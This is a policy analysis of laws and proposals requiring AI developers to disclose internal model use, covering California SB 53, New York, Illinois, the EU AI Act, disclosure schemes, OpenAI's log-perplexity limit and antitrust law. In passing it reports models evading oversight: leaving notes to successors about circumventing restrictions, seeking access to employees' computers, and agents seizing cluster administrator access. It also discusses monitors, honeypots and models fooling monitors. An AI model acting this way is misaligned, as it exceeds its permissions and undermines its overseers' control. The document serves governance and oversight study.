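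Some purely internal events become public, but in all of the following cases someone inside the company had to decide to talk. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model in use at OpenAI had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting around the company's restrictions. OpenAI's post of 20 July describes the long-running model trying to get into computers used by other employees for no good reason, which no outsider could have observed. Insiders also spoke to Axios in November.

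OpenAI also revealed that the agents from the Hugging Face case had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. It disclosed this while explaining an already public attack on another company. It is not known whether OpenAI would have published this if the agents had stayed inside its network.

Rivals can search for traces themselves instead of waiting for victims or insiders to report an incident. Within days of the first report on the German wiki, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites, and one researcher told the agency, "We have no idea how much is out there." Volunteers kept finding others, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A developer with more staff and computing power could presumably search faster than volunteers. But it would find only what agents had left on public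 websites, and an engineer who uses an unreleased model to write training code doesn't need to leave anything there.

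## What the laws require developers to report about internal use

Competitors have mostly learned about a developer's internal use from leaks, incidents and whatever the developer chose to publish. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to report some information about it. But most of that information goes to officials, and competitors have no right to read it.

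### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. By the time of deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must give the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to say when their own staff started using the model, so Anthropic went beyond these requirements when it published that date for Mythos Preview.

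Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception could matter in a case like Mythos Preview, which some customers were already trying by 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published the system card. If those customers were using the model for their own work, a report was due when they got access, but if they were mainly evaluating it, no report was due yet. An outsider would have to know what the customers were doing to tell whether a report was due.

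Separate duties apply to internal use. Every large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

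A rival can read the framework, except for parts redacted for trade secrecy, security or similar reasons. The rival will learn how the developer plans to make decisions about internal use, but not which models staff are using or when they started using them.

The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how heavily they rely on its work. A developer could let a few hundred engineers use a model for a month and argue that this wasn't yet extensive use.

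Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing. OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. OES may forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. OES also doesn't have to include the summaries in the anonymised report on incidents that it must produce each year from 2027.

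Even a rival that could read every summary might not learn whether a developer was using a new model for AI research. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This list doesn't include speeding up AI research, so a developer that promised a rival to keep a new model out of AI research for 90 days could break the promise on the first day and still comply with SB 53.

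Officials can do little to check the summaries. The law sets no minimum content for them. Transformer reports that a single AI science adviser at OES reviews them and can do little more than alert the attorney general. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told Transformer that outsiders cannot know what companies have filed.

Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, a materially false statement or a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so a rival that suspected a breach couldn't bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

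Employees may be the attorney general's best source. SB 53's special protections for staff who report dangers or violations cover only those whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write training code usually wouldn't qualify. Older California law protects all employees who report violations of the law, but breaking a private promise to a competitor doesn't violate the law.

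### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A developer must tell OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and say whether it involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few of the incidents in 2026 seem likely to meet the definition. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion seemingly didn't qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

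The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified, and if OpenAI had discovered it that day, the report would have been due on 27 August, ten weeks after the breach happened and four weeks before Australia's prime minister made it public. The report would have gone to OES in confidence, so OpenAI's competitors would still not have learned of the breach until the prime minister's announcement.

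### How public reporting became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have let rivals see much more. It would have required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each developer would have set its own schedule, in days, and could have redacted trade secrets and sensitive security information.

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the argument for publication: the most serious risks might appear well before a model's release, so reports on released models would come too late to help people prepare.

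The bill's author also agreed in July to count it as a reportable incident when a model first crossed a danger threshold. Developers would have set the thresholds themselves, but they would have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days, whether or not they planned to release the model.

Both provisions were gone from the bill by September. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of public reporting on internal use among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The bill's author had also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee still argued that serious risks might appear before release, but now used that argument to support the confidential summaries. According to Transformer, fierce opposition from companies led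 to the negotiations in which the public reporting requirement was dropped.

The California Legislature justified keeping assessments of internal use secret by finding that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected even to the confidential summaries. They called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the information. Their September letter is about the summaries that remained in the bill, so it isn't direct evidence of why companies had opposed publication. But their worries about security and trade secrets would apply even more strongly to public reports.

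Anthropic supported the September version, arguing that without the law, developers could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a good argument for a common rule, because a developer loses less by disclosing something if its rivals must disclose it too. But the argument is stronger for public reports, because each developer can see whether the others are complying. With confidential summaries, each has to trust OES to notice if a competitor submits only generalities.

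The security objection is strongest for details of a developer's weaknesses, such as gaps in its monitoring, and much weaker for the date staff started using a model. Redactions under the July version could have hidden the weaknesses and kept the date, but developers would have chosen what to redact and might have left little to read.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same text on internal use, including the undefined word "extensively", but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Officials can use the registrations to see which companies to watch, but not which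 models those companies use internally. The department can also issue regulations, which Transformer suggests could specify what the reports must contain.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from January 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is good.

A developer might be able to use these laws to strengthen a promise to a rival. If it wrote the promise into its published framework, breaking it could lead to a penalty in California, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois might check whether the developer was keeping it. The promise would have to concern catastrophic risk to belong in a framework. The developer could still withdraw it, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which is sooner than most of the delays in 2026. A $1 million penalty is small compared with the value of a lead in AI research,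 but a written promise would still give an official or auditor something definite to check.

### Whether EU law covers internal use

The EU's AI Act applies mainly when a developer "places on the market" a model or system, by first making it available to others in the EU, or "puts into service" a system, by supplying it for first use. Under Article 3, first use includes the developer's "own use".

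The second trigger seems to cover internal deployment, but it applies to AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply to the models themselves, and Article 2 mentions these models only in connection with placing them on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the rules cover a model that stays inside the company.

Pistillo argues that a model used only inside the company that developed it usually counts as placed on the market under the EU AI Act. He relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to code, tools and computers, which makes it part of a system.

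Article 2 also contains two exceptions for research, which Pistillo reads narrowly. The first covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. He thinks this is meant for systems such as models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and that using AI to build the next commercial model wouldn't qualify. The second covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. In his view, this exception ends when internal deployment begins.

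There are good reasons to doubt this reading. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly say whether it covers internal use, and Kwon and Casper call its key boundaries untested. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. AI research that leads to the next product is arguably essential, but a developer could argue that its customers are buying a different model. Pistillo's argument is also about internal deployment in the EU, and a developer's research staff may all be in California.

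The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers internal use more directly. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, which SB 53 doesn't require.

Measure 7.1 requires the information closest to what a rival developer would want to know. Signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

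The timing of that description depends on the same legal dispute. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must submit these detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the AI Office would mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures. But if an internally used model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the developer should arguably submit a detailed report when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper accept Pistillo's argument that such models are covered, but they don't explain why that argument wouldn't also apply to the reports.

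| Document | What triggers it | Who receives it | When it is due | Can a rival read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| California transparency report | Deployment to a third party | The public | By the time of deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No |
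| California incident report | A critical safety incident | OES | Within 15 days of discovery | No |
| New York internal-use summary | As in California | State officials | Quarterly | No |
| New York incident report | A critical safety incident | State officials | Within 72 hours | No |
| EU model report under the Code | Placing a model on the market, which may include some internal use | European AI Office | At that point, with updates after material changes | Not in full |

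### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that these laws share. One is scope, because a law may leave unclear whether internal use counts at all (as in the EU) or how much of it counts (as with the word "extensively" in California and New York).

The laws also rely on assessments at particular times, which leaves a gap because a model in internal use can change every day. A developer has to keep a commercial model fairly stable because customers build products on it, but engineers can retrain an internal model, give it new tools or split it into several versions whenever they like.

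For example, suppose a developer assesses a model on 1 January and then retrains it every night on the company's own code. Each night's training raises its score on a set of research tasks by 0.5%. By 1 April, after 90 nights, the score is 57% higher. In February, staff also let the model start training runs by itself.

In California, the developer would send OES a summary of the January assessment, and the next summary would be due three months later. An official reading the January summary in late March would learn about a much weaker model, with fewer permissions, than the one then in use. The law also mentions written updates "as appropriate", but the developer decides when that is.

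Kwon and Casper describe a similar case and blame the developer's freedom to decide which changes are substantial. The gap in SB 53 is even wider for unreleased models. The developer's decision about what is substantial matters only for the public reports due at deployment, so if a model never leaves the company, no such report is due, however much the model changes.

The EU's Code would handle this case better, if it applied. Signatories must update their model report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists access to additional tools as an example of such a change. The new permission in February might therefore require an update. But the developer decides whether a change is material. Suppose it sets the threshold at a 5% gain. If it compares each version with the previous night's, it will never reach the threshold. If it compares each version with the last one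 it reported on, it will have to update the report every ten nights, or nine times in the quarter.

OES would learn about a change made on 2 January roughly three months later, if the April assessment picked it up. A rival would learn nothing from OES, so if it had no other source, the threat of retaliation couldn't deter a breach, whatever the payoffs.

The third gap is that regulators depend on developers to tell them which models exist. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than OES receives. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and a company that used a powerful model only internally might give them no reason to ask. New York's registration rule helps officials find companies but not models.

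### The case for tying duties to release

Some of these problems disappear if developers have to report only when they release a model. The developer, its rivals and a court can usually establish the release date, so anyone can notice if a required document is missing, as reporters did with Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Internal use often has no clear deployment date. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a model may pass gradually from experiments into everyday work. An unclear reporting trigger also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. A careful company will interpret "extensively" broadly and report early, while a less careful one will interpret it narrowly, and officials will have trouble telling which is right.

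Requiring a report on every version of a model could also hinder research. Developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and they discard many versions along the way. Staff would spend time documenting versions they might abandon within a week, and might run fewer experiments, including safety experiments.

A useful report on internal use would also reveal much of what competitors most want to know, such as what a developer's best model can do and how the developer builds and tests its models. An office that collected these reports from every large developer would be an obvious target for spies. Leaks could also make the race more dangerous, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams sometimes skimp on safety when they can see how close their rivals are.

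Finally, release greatly increases the number of people who can misuse a model. A developer knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do, but it knows much less about millions of customers.

These are strong reasons to keep internal-use rules narrow and to protect what developers report, but weaker reasons to have no such rules, because a law that applied only at release would miss some important models. Anthropic, for example, would never have had to report on Model 2, which it used heavily but had no plans to release. Such a law would also make releasing a model more burdensome than keeping it in-house, which could lead developers to compete more through models they keep hidden.

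Other industries protect their secrets while still giving regulators access before a product goes on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before they test a drug on people.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. This would be easier to check than a trigger based on "extensive" use, but it would match the risk less well. A model might use far more computing power summarising meetings than redesigning the training process.

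Confidential reports address much of the concern about trade secrets, but they don't help a rival decide whether to keep its own promise. Even if OES had good evidence that a developer was keeping its promise, SB 53 provides no procedure for telling the rival.

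## Proposals for disclosing internal deployment

Researchers have suggested several ways to fill the gaps in these laws. Most want developers to report regularly on the models they use internally, with a short version for the public and a detailed one for regulators. A rival would get only the public version, so its ability to check a commitment would depend heavily on which facts that version includes and how soon they appear.

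### Early proposals

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing models just before release isn't enough. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can harm the public before its release, because someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals its developer never intended. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to publish their policies for deciding whether to build larger models, for disclosing dangerous capabilities, and for reducing the risks of internal use.

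METR didn't expect developers to announce every new capability at once. People who find a security flaw in software often keep quiet until the vendor has fixed it, and METR thought developers could take a similar approach. It also acknowledged that secrecy offers some protection against theft. But it set no deadlines, so a developer could follow its advice and still not mention a model for months.

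According to Charnock and colleagues, Stix and colleagues (in April 2025) and Acharya and Delaney (later that year) proposed regular reports on internal models, along with outside evaluations or oversight bodies. Charnock and colleagues thought it was still unclear what such a report should contain, and wrote a list of questions for developers to answer.

### What a report should contain

The questions fall into four categories. Some examples:

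| Category | Sample questions | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model score on public tests of AI research ability? What share of the computing power for running models internally does it use? | The answers could reveal research strategy or a new training run |
| Usage | Which kinds of task does it do? How long does it work without human steering? | Competitors could copy new uses |
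| Safety mitigations | How does the developer monitor the model? Has it tested whether the model can fool the monitors? | Attackers could learn about weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited? Roughly how many employees have access? | Poor internal rules would look bad |

Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer all the questions, but suggest starting with four that offer large benefits at little cost:

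1. What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
2. Broadly, how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

A regulator worried about accidents would learn a lot from these answers. A rival checking whether a developer had waited 90 days before using a new model for AI research would also need to know when staff started using it and what they used it for. The model's uses are on the full list but not the shortlist. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority and left it out of their table. That makes sense if the aim is safety, since a model's permissions probably matter more than its start date. But a developer could answer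 every question without giving the start date, which is needed to check a promise to wait.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report when a developer's internal use changes significantly or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a system card may leave out models that staff use for research but not directly to build the released model. The 90-day limit is easy to check because anyone can see when a report is late. The other trigger depends on what counts as a "significant change", which they leave for future work. They also admit that frequent changes could tempt developers to rush their reports or fill them in badly.

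Under the proposals, developers would address most worries about trade secrets by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A developer could say that a model writes code and generates training data without saying where in the pipeline it does so. It could also tell regulators immediately which family a model belongs to and tell the public a little later. Developers already publish some information of this kind. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding product Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has reported that staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average.

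Charnock and colleagues argue that describing how a developer trains a model to behave usually reveals no specific security weaknesses, but describing how it monitors the model for misbehavior might help someone get around the monitors. They propose that developers give the sensitive details to regulators or auditors through secure channels.

The third objection is that disclosure could make rivals speed up. If a developer reports that the share of its computing power going to internal research has risen from 20% to 40%, competitors may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and would keep such figures confidential if publishing them might make the race worse. Elsewhere they call the risk minimal, because regulators and other outsiders would be better able to oversee safety. This is a weak reply, since giving regulators this information won't make competitors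 less afraid of falling behind.

All these solutions move information from the public version to the confidential one. That addresses most of the objections, but it also withholds from a rival much of what it could use to decide whether to keep its own promise.

### Reports triggered by a riskier model

Delaney and colleagues focus on whether a model is safe to use internally. They want the developer to make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The safety case should cover harm by the model itself and harm by insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse or steal the model. For each kind of harm, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity.

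A model might sabotage the training of its successor. Tests of its hacking and AI research skills show whether it has the means. To learn about its motives, the developer can place it in a "honeypot", a test in which it appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave. Its opportunities depend on its permissions and on how well the developer monitors it. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments that a model lacks the means will weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable. They think developers will have to rely more on evidence about motives in the long run.

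A developer would decide whether to report by answering three questions:

1. **Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released?** It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new kind of training that makes its goals harder to check. If not, only ordinary reporting duties apply.
2. **Does the last safety case still hold?** If a new model or a serious incident has undermined it, the developer sends an update within 14 days. The update can be short if only part of the argument has changed.
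3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer reports anyway, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would probably have passed the first test, because Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If the old safety case no longer held, Anthropic would have had to send a new one within 14 days. The public learned about Model 2 from a report already a month out of date when it appeared.

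Regulators would get nearly everything, including a technical annex and the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusions. The public would get a summary, from which the developer could remove trade secrets and anything dangerous. Delaney and colleagues warn that AI systems may also read the summary and could learn from it how to avoid detection. Information about insider threats would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because knowing who has access to a model's weights and how the company monitors them would help a thief. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of their own break-in tests.

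Delaney and colleagues ask for a brief description of what staff have used the models for, especially in important decisions such as approving a training run. They place this description in the part of the report that they consider more suitable for a public summary. If a developer published it in full, a rival could see whether staff had used the model to help develop its successor.

The first question compares an internal model with the models the same developer has released, so the special reporting duty can end before a promised waiting period is over. Suppose a developer promises not to use a new model for AI research for 90 days, but releases it on day 20. If staff use the same version as customers, the model is no longer riskier than anything the company has released, and the reporting duty ends with 70 days of the waiting period left.

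### Measuring how much research AI does

Both of these schemes produce largely descriptive reports. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes metrics that developers and outside organisations could track over time, including how much research spending goes on capital, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the people or tools overseeing them.

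Several measures are necessary because a single one, such as capital's share of spending, can be ambiguous. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $3 billion on computers, capital accounts for 75%. If it spends $4 billion on computers the next year and the same amount on staff, the share rises to 80%. The extra billion may have paid for AI agents that do researchers' work, or for larger experiments that people designed. Delaney and colleagues list narrower measures that help distinguish these cases, several of them taken from Chan and colleagues. One compares what the company spends on running models for AI research with what it pays its researchers. Another compares the computing power used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the amount used for people's experiments.

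Surveys of staff need particular care. Delaney and colleagues want to know how the developer worded the questions, who answered, and how long they spent on each answer. They also want developers to say what kind of speed-up is being reported. An engineer who runs four AI agents at once may feel four times as productive, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the project may finish only a little sooner. This may help explain why Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the company said its research hadn't doubled in speed.

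Chan and colleagues also want to measure whether people are still in control of the research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), they propose tracking how many serious and minor defects get into the work and how long people take to find each kind. They also suggest telling an AI system to sabotage experiments to see whether the company's normal monitoring catches it.

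A rival could use these numbers only if the developers had agreed on limits. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Chan and colleagues don't clearly say when automation becomes excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of research automation, but neither has said at what level it would hold back. If Anthropic had promised to stop when Claude led 30% of its AI research, competitors could have seen from its August figure of 26% that it was approaching the limit.

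Developers also choose their own measures and publish them when they like. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls for a minimum standard of transparency about how much research developers hand over to internal AI agents, partly because model reports cover individual models at release and don't describe how the company organises its research. A common standard would let a rival compare two companies, which it can't do when Anthropic reports a share of work and OpenAI reports a length of task. But the standard would describe each company as a whole, so a rival still couldn't tell whether staff had used a particular new model too early.

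### OpenAI's proposal to limit pre-training

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers could share with one another and use to set common limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published years of the company's results and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where it stood.

The measure is *log-perplexity*, also known as cross-entropy loss. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, and log-perplexity shows how well it does this. The developer takes a text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* tokens:

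log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a 100% chance would score 0, while one that always gave it a 50% chance would score 0.69.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | New abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
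| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| OpenAI's models in 2026 | Below 0.8 | About 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Unknown |

The third column assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the breakthroughs in mathematics began when OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

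He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no initial limit or date. Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), reported that the proposal doesn't precisely define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would check.

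A promise not to build a powerful model yet has an important advantage over a promise about internal use, because a rival wouldn't need to know what the developer's engineers were doing with the model. "Nobody trains a model that scores below 0.7" is also much more definite than "nobody uses a new model extensively for AI research". The rival would still have to find out whether the developer had a hidden model that scored below the limit.

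Pachocki admits four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes in full. The first is that scores from different developers are hard to compare. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which rivals presumably don't have. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models' negative logarithms for a file each add up to 720. A model that divides the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.72, while one that divides it into 800 scores 0.90, although both predicted the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would solve that part of the problem, but a model trained on more code would still have an advantage on a test that uses code.

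Second, log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. OpenAI could match scores to abilities only after building the models, so setting a limit of 0.7 would partly mean guessing what models with lower scores could do.

The third weakness, and the most serious for a limit, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still built GPT-5.2. The agreement would also have given them a strong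 reason to put more effort into the later stages of training, which is another case of the substitution effect.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some tokens are impossible to predict. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.8 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance. If it is 0.3, the same improvement covers a fifth. Progress may therefore look slow on the graph when small gains matter most.

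Critics made some of the same points. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different developers aren't directly comparable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), published ten months before Pachocki's post, shows mathematically that the model with better perplexity isn't always more accurate. For example, on a test with ten tokens, one model might give nine correct tokens a 60% chance each and the tenth only 1%, for a score of 0.92. Another might give seven correct tokens 60% and the other three 40%, for a score of 0.63. If each model picks any token it gives more than 50%, and the second picks the wrong one whenever the correct token has 40%, the first gets nine right and the second gets seven, even though the second has the lower, and therefore better,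 score.

OpenAI's graph may also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI didn't adjust for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the shape, and still finds the measure very useful as one of several. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

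Early news reports mentioned no reply from other developers, and Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from them. Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do but hasn't named a specific alternative. He suggests developers begin by publishing scores for their own successive models, even if nobody can compare those scores with other companies'. Rivals could then see whether a company's progress was speeding up, though not whether the company was ahead.

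Armstrong and colleagues were worried about the kind of information in OpenAI's graph. Under a limit on log-perplexity, a developer's score is also its evidence of compliance, so it can't share that evidence without revealing the score. An intermediary could reduce this problem by telling rivals only whether each developer was above or below the limit.

### A model used for ten weeks and never released

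Suppose a developer builds a model that is clearly more capable than anything it sells. Its staff use the model for coding and AI research from day 1 to day 70, and the developer never releases it. The developer published its last regular report 30 days before this use began, and the next is due on day 60, in week 9. Assume that the developer reports honestly, includes Chan and colleagues' measures in its regular reports, and publishes a log-perplexity score as soon as pre-training ends.

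| Scheme | What the public learns | What a regulator learns | What a rival could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only at release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| METR's 2025 proposal | General policies, before week 1 | The same | How the developer makes decisions, but nothing certain about this model |
| Charnock and colleagues, if the model counts as a significant change | A summary, as early as week 1 | Details, as early as week 1 | That the model exists, roughly how good it is, and perhaps what kinds of task it does |
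| Charnock and colleagues, if it doesn't | A summary in week 9 | Details in week 9 | The same, about eight weeks later |
| Delaney and colleagues | A redacted summary, probably in week 2 | A full safety case and the insider-threat annex by the end of week 2 | That the model exists and perhaps what it does, depending on the redactions |
| Chan and colleagues | Company-wide figures in week 9 | The same, perhaps in more detail | That AI may be doing more of the research, but not which model |
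| Log-perplexity | A score before week 1 | The same | How good the model's pre-training was, but not how staff use it |

With these dates, rivals would wait much less time than in 2026, when they might have waited seven months for a half-yearly report. Even week 9 falls just within the two-month limit used earlier to illustrate a self-enforcing commitment.

But the dates show when a rival would learn about the model, and it might not learn of a breach until much later. Staff stopped using this model after 70 days, so any use of it to build its successor would have broken the 90-day wait that Amodei suggested. A public summary saying "coding and research assistance" could describe a serious breach or harmless work on customer products, and the regulator might be the only one with enough detail to tell which.

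The rival would also have trouble finding out that staff had stopped using the model. If the developer followed the proposal by Delaney and colleagues and sent a report at the end of week 2, its next regular report would come in week 15, five weeks after the last use. If the two companies had agreed to stop using such models, the rival would have to keep to the agreement for those five weeks without knowing whether the developer was doing the same.

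The 90-day schedule would look weaker if the developer in the example had not considered the model a significant change and had published its regular report the day before staff started using it. The next report would then be due on day 90, in week 13, after staff had stopped using the model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report the internal share of computing power as an average over the previous month. Staff would have used the model on only 11 of those 30 days, so the average would understate how much they had relied on it. A developer that wanted to hide a short burst of research could start it right after a report. Publishing a start date and an end date for every internal model would make this much harder and would take only a line or two.

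### Antitrust law

To turn any of these proposals into an agreement, developers would also have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, the agreements prohibited by Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment".

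Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agree that neither will release a new model before June. Customers have to wait longer for both products, and neither company has to worry that the other will release first. Price-fixing cartels often restrict output for the same reasons. An agreement to stay above a certain log-perplexity would match the EU's wording even more closely, since its only purpose would be to limit technical development.

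Saying that the agreement is for safety may not be enough to defend it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it was based on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. The argument that racing makes AI dangerous sounds uncomfortably similar, so developers would probably do better to argue that a narrow safety standard gives customers a better product. EU law exempts agreements that bring progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, if the restrictions are indispensable and don't eliminate competition.

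Antitrust authorities have acted against carmakers for agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A court might well care that AI developers would be holding back a technology that could endanger the public, rather than one that protected it. Still, neither case depended on price fixing.

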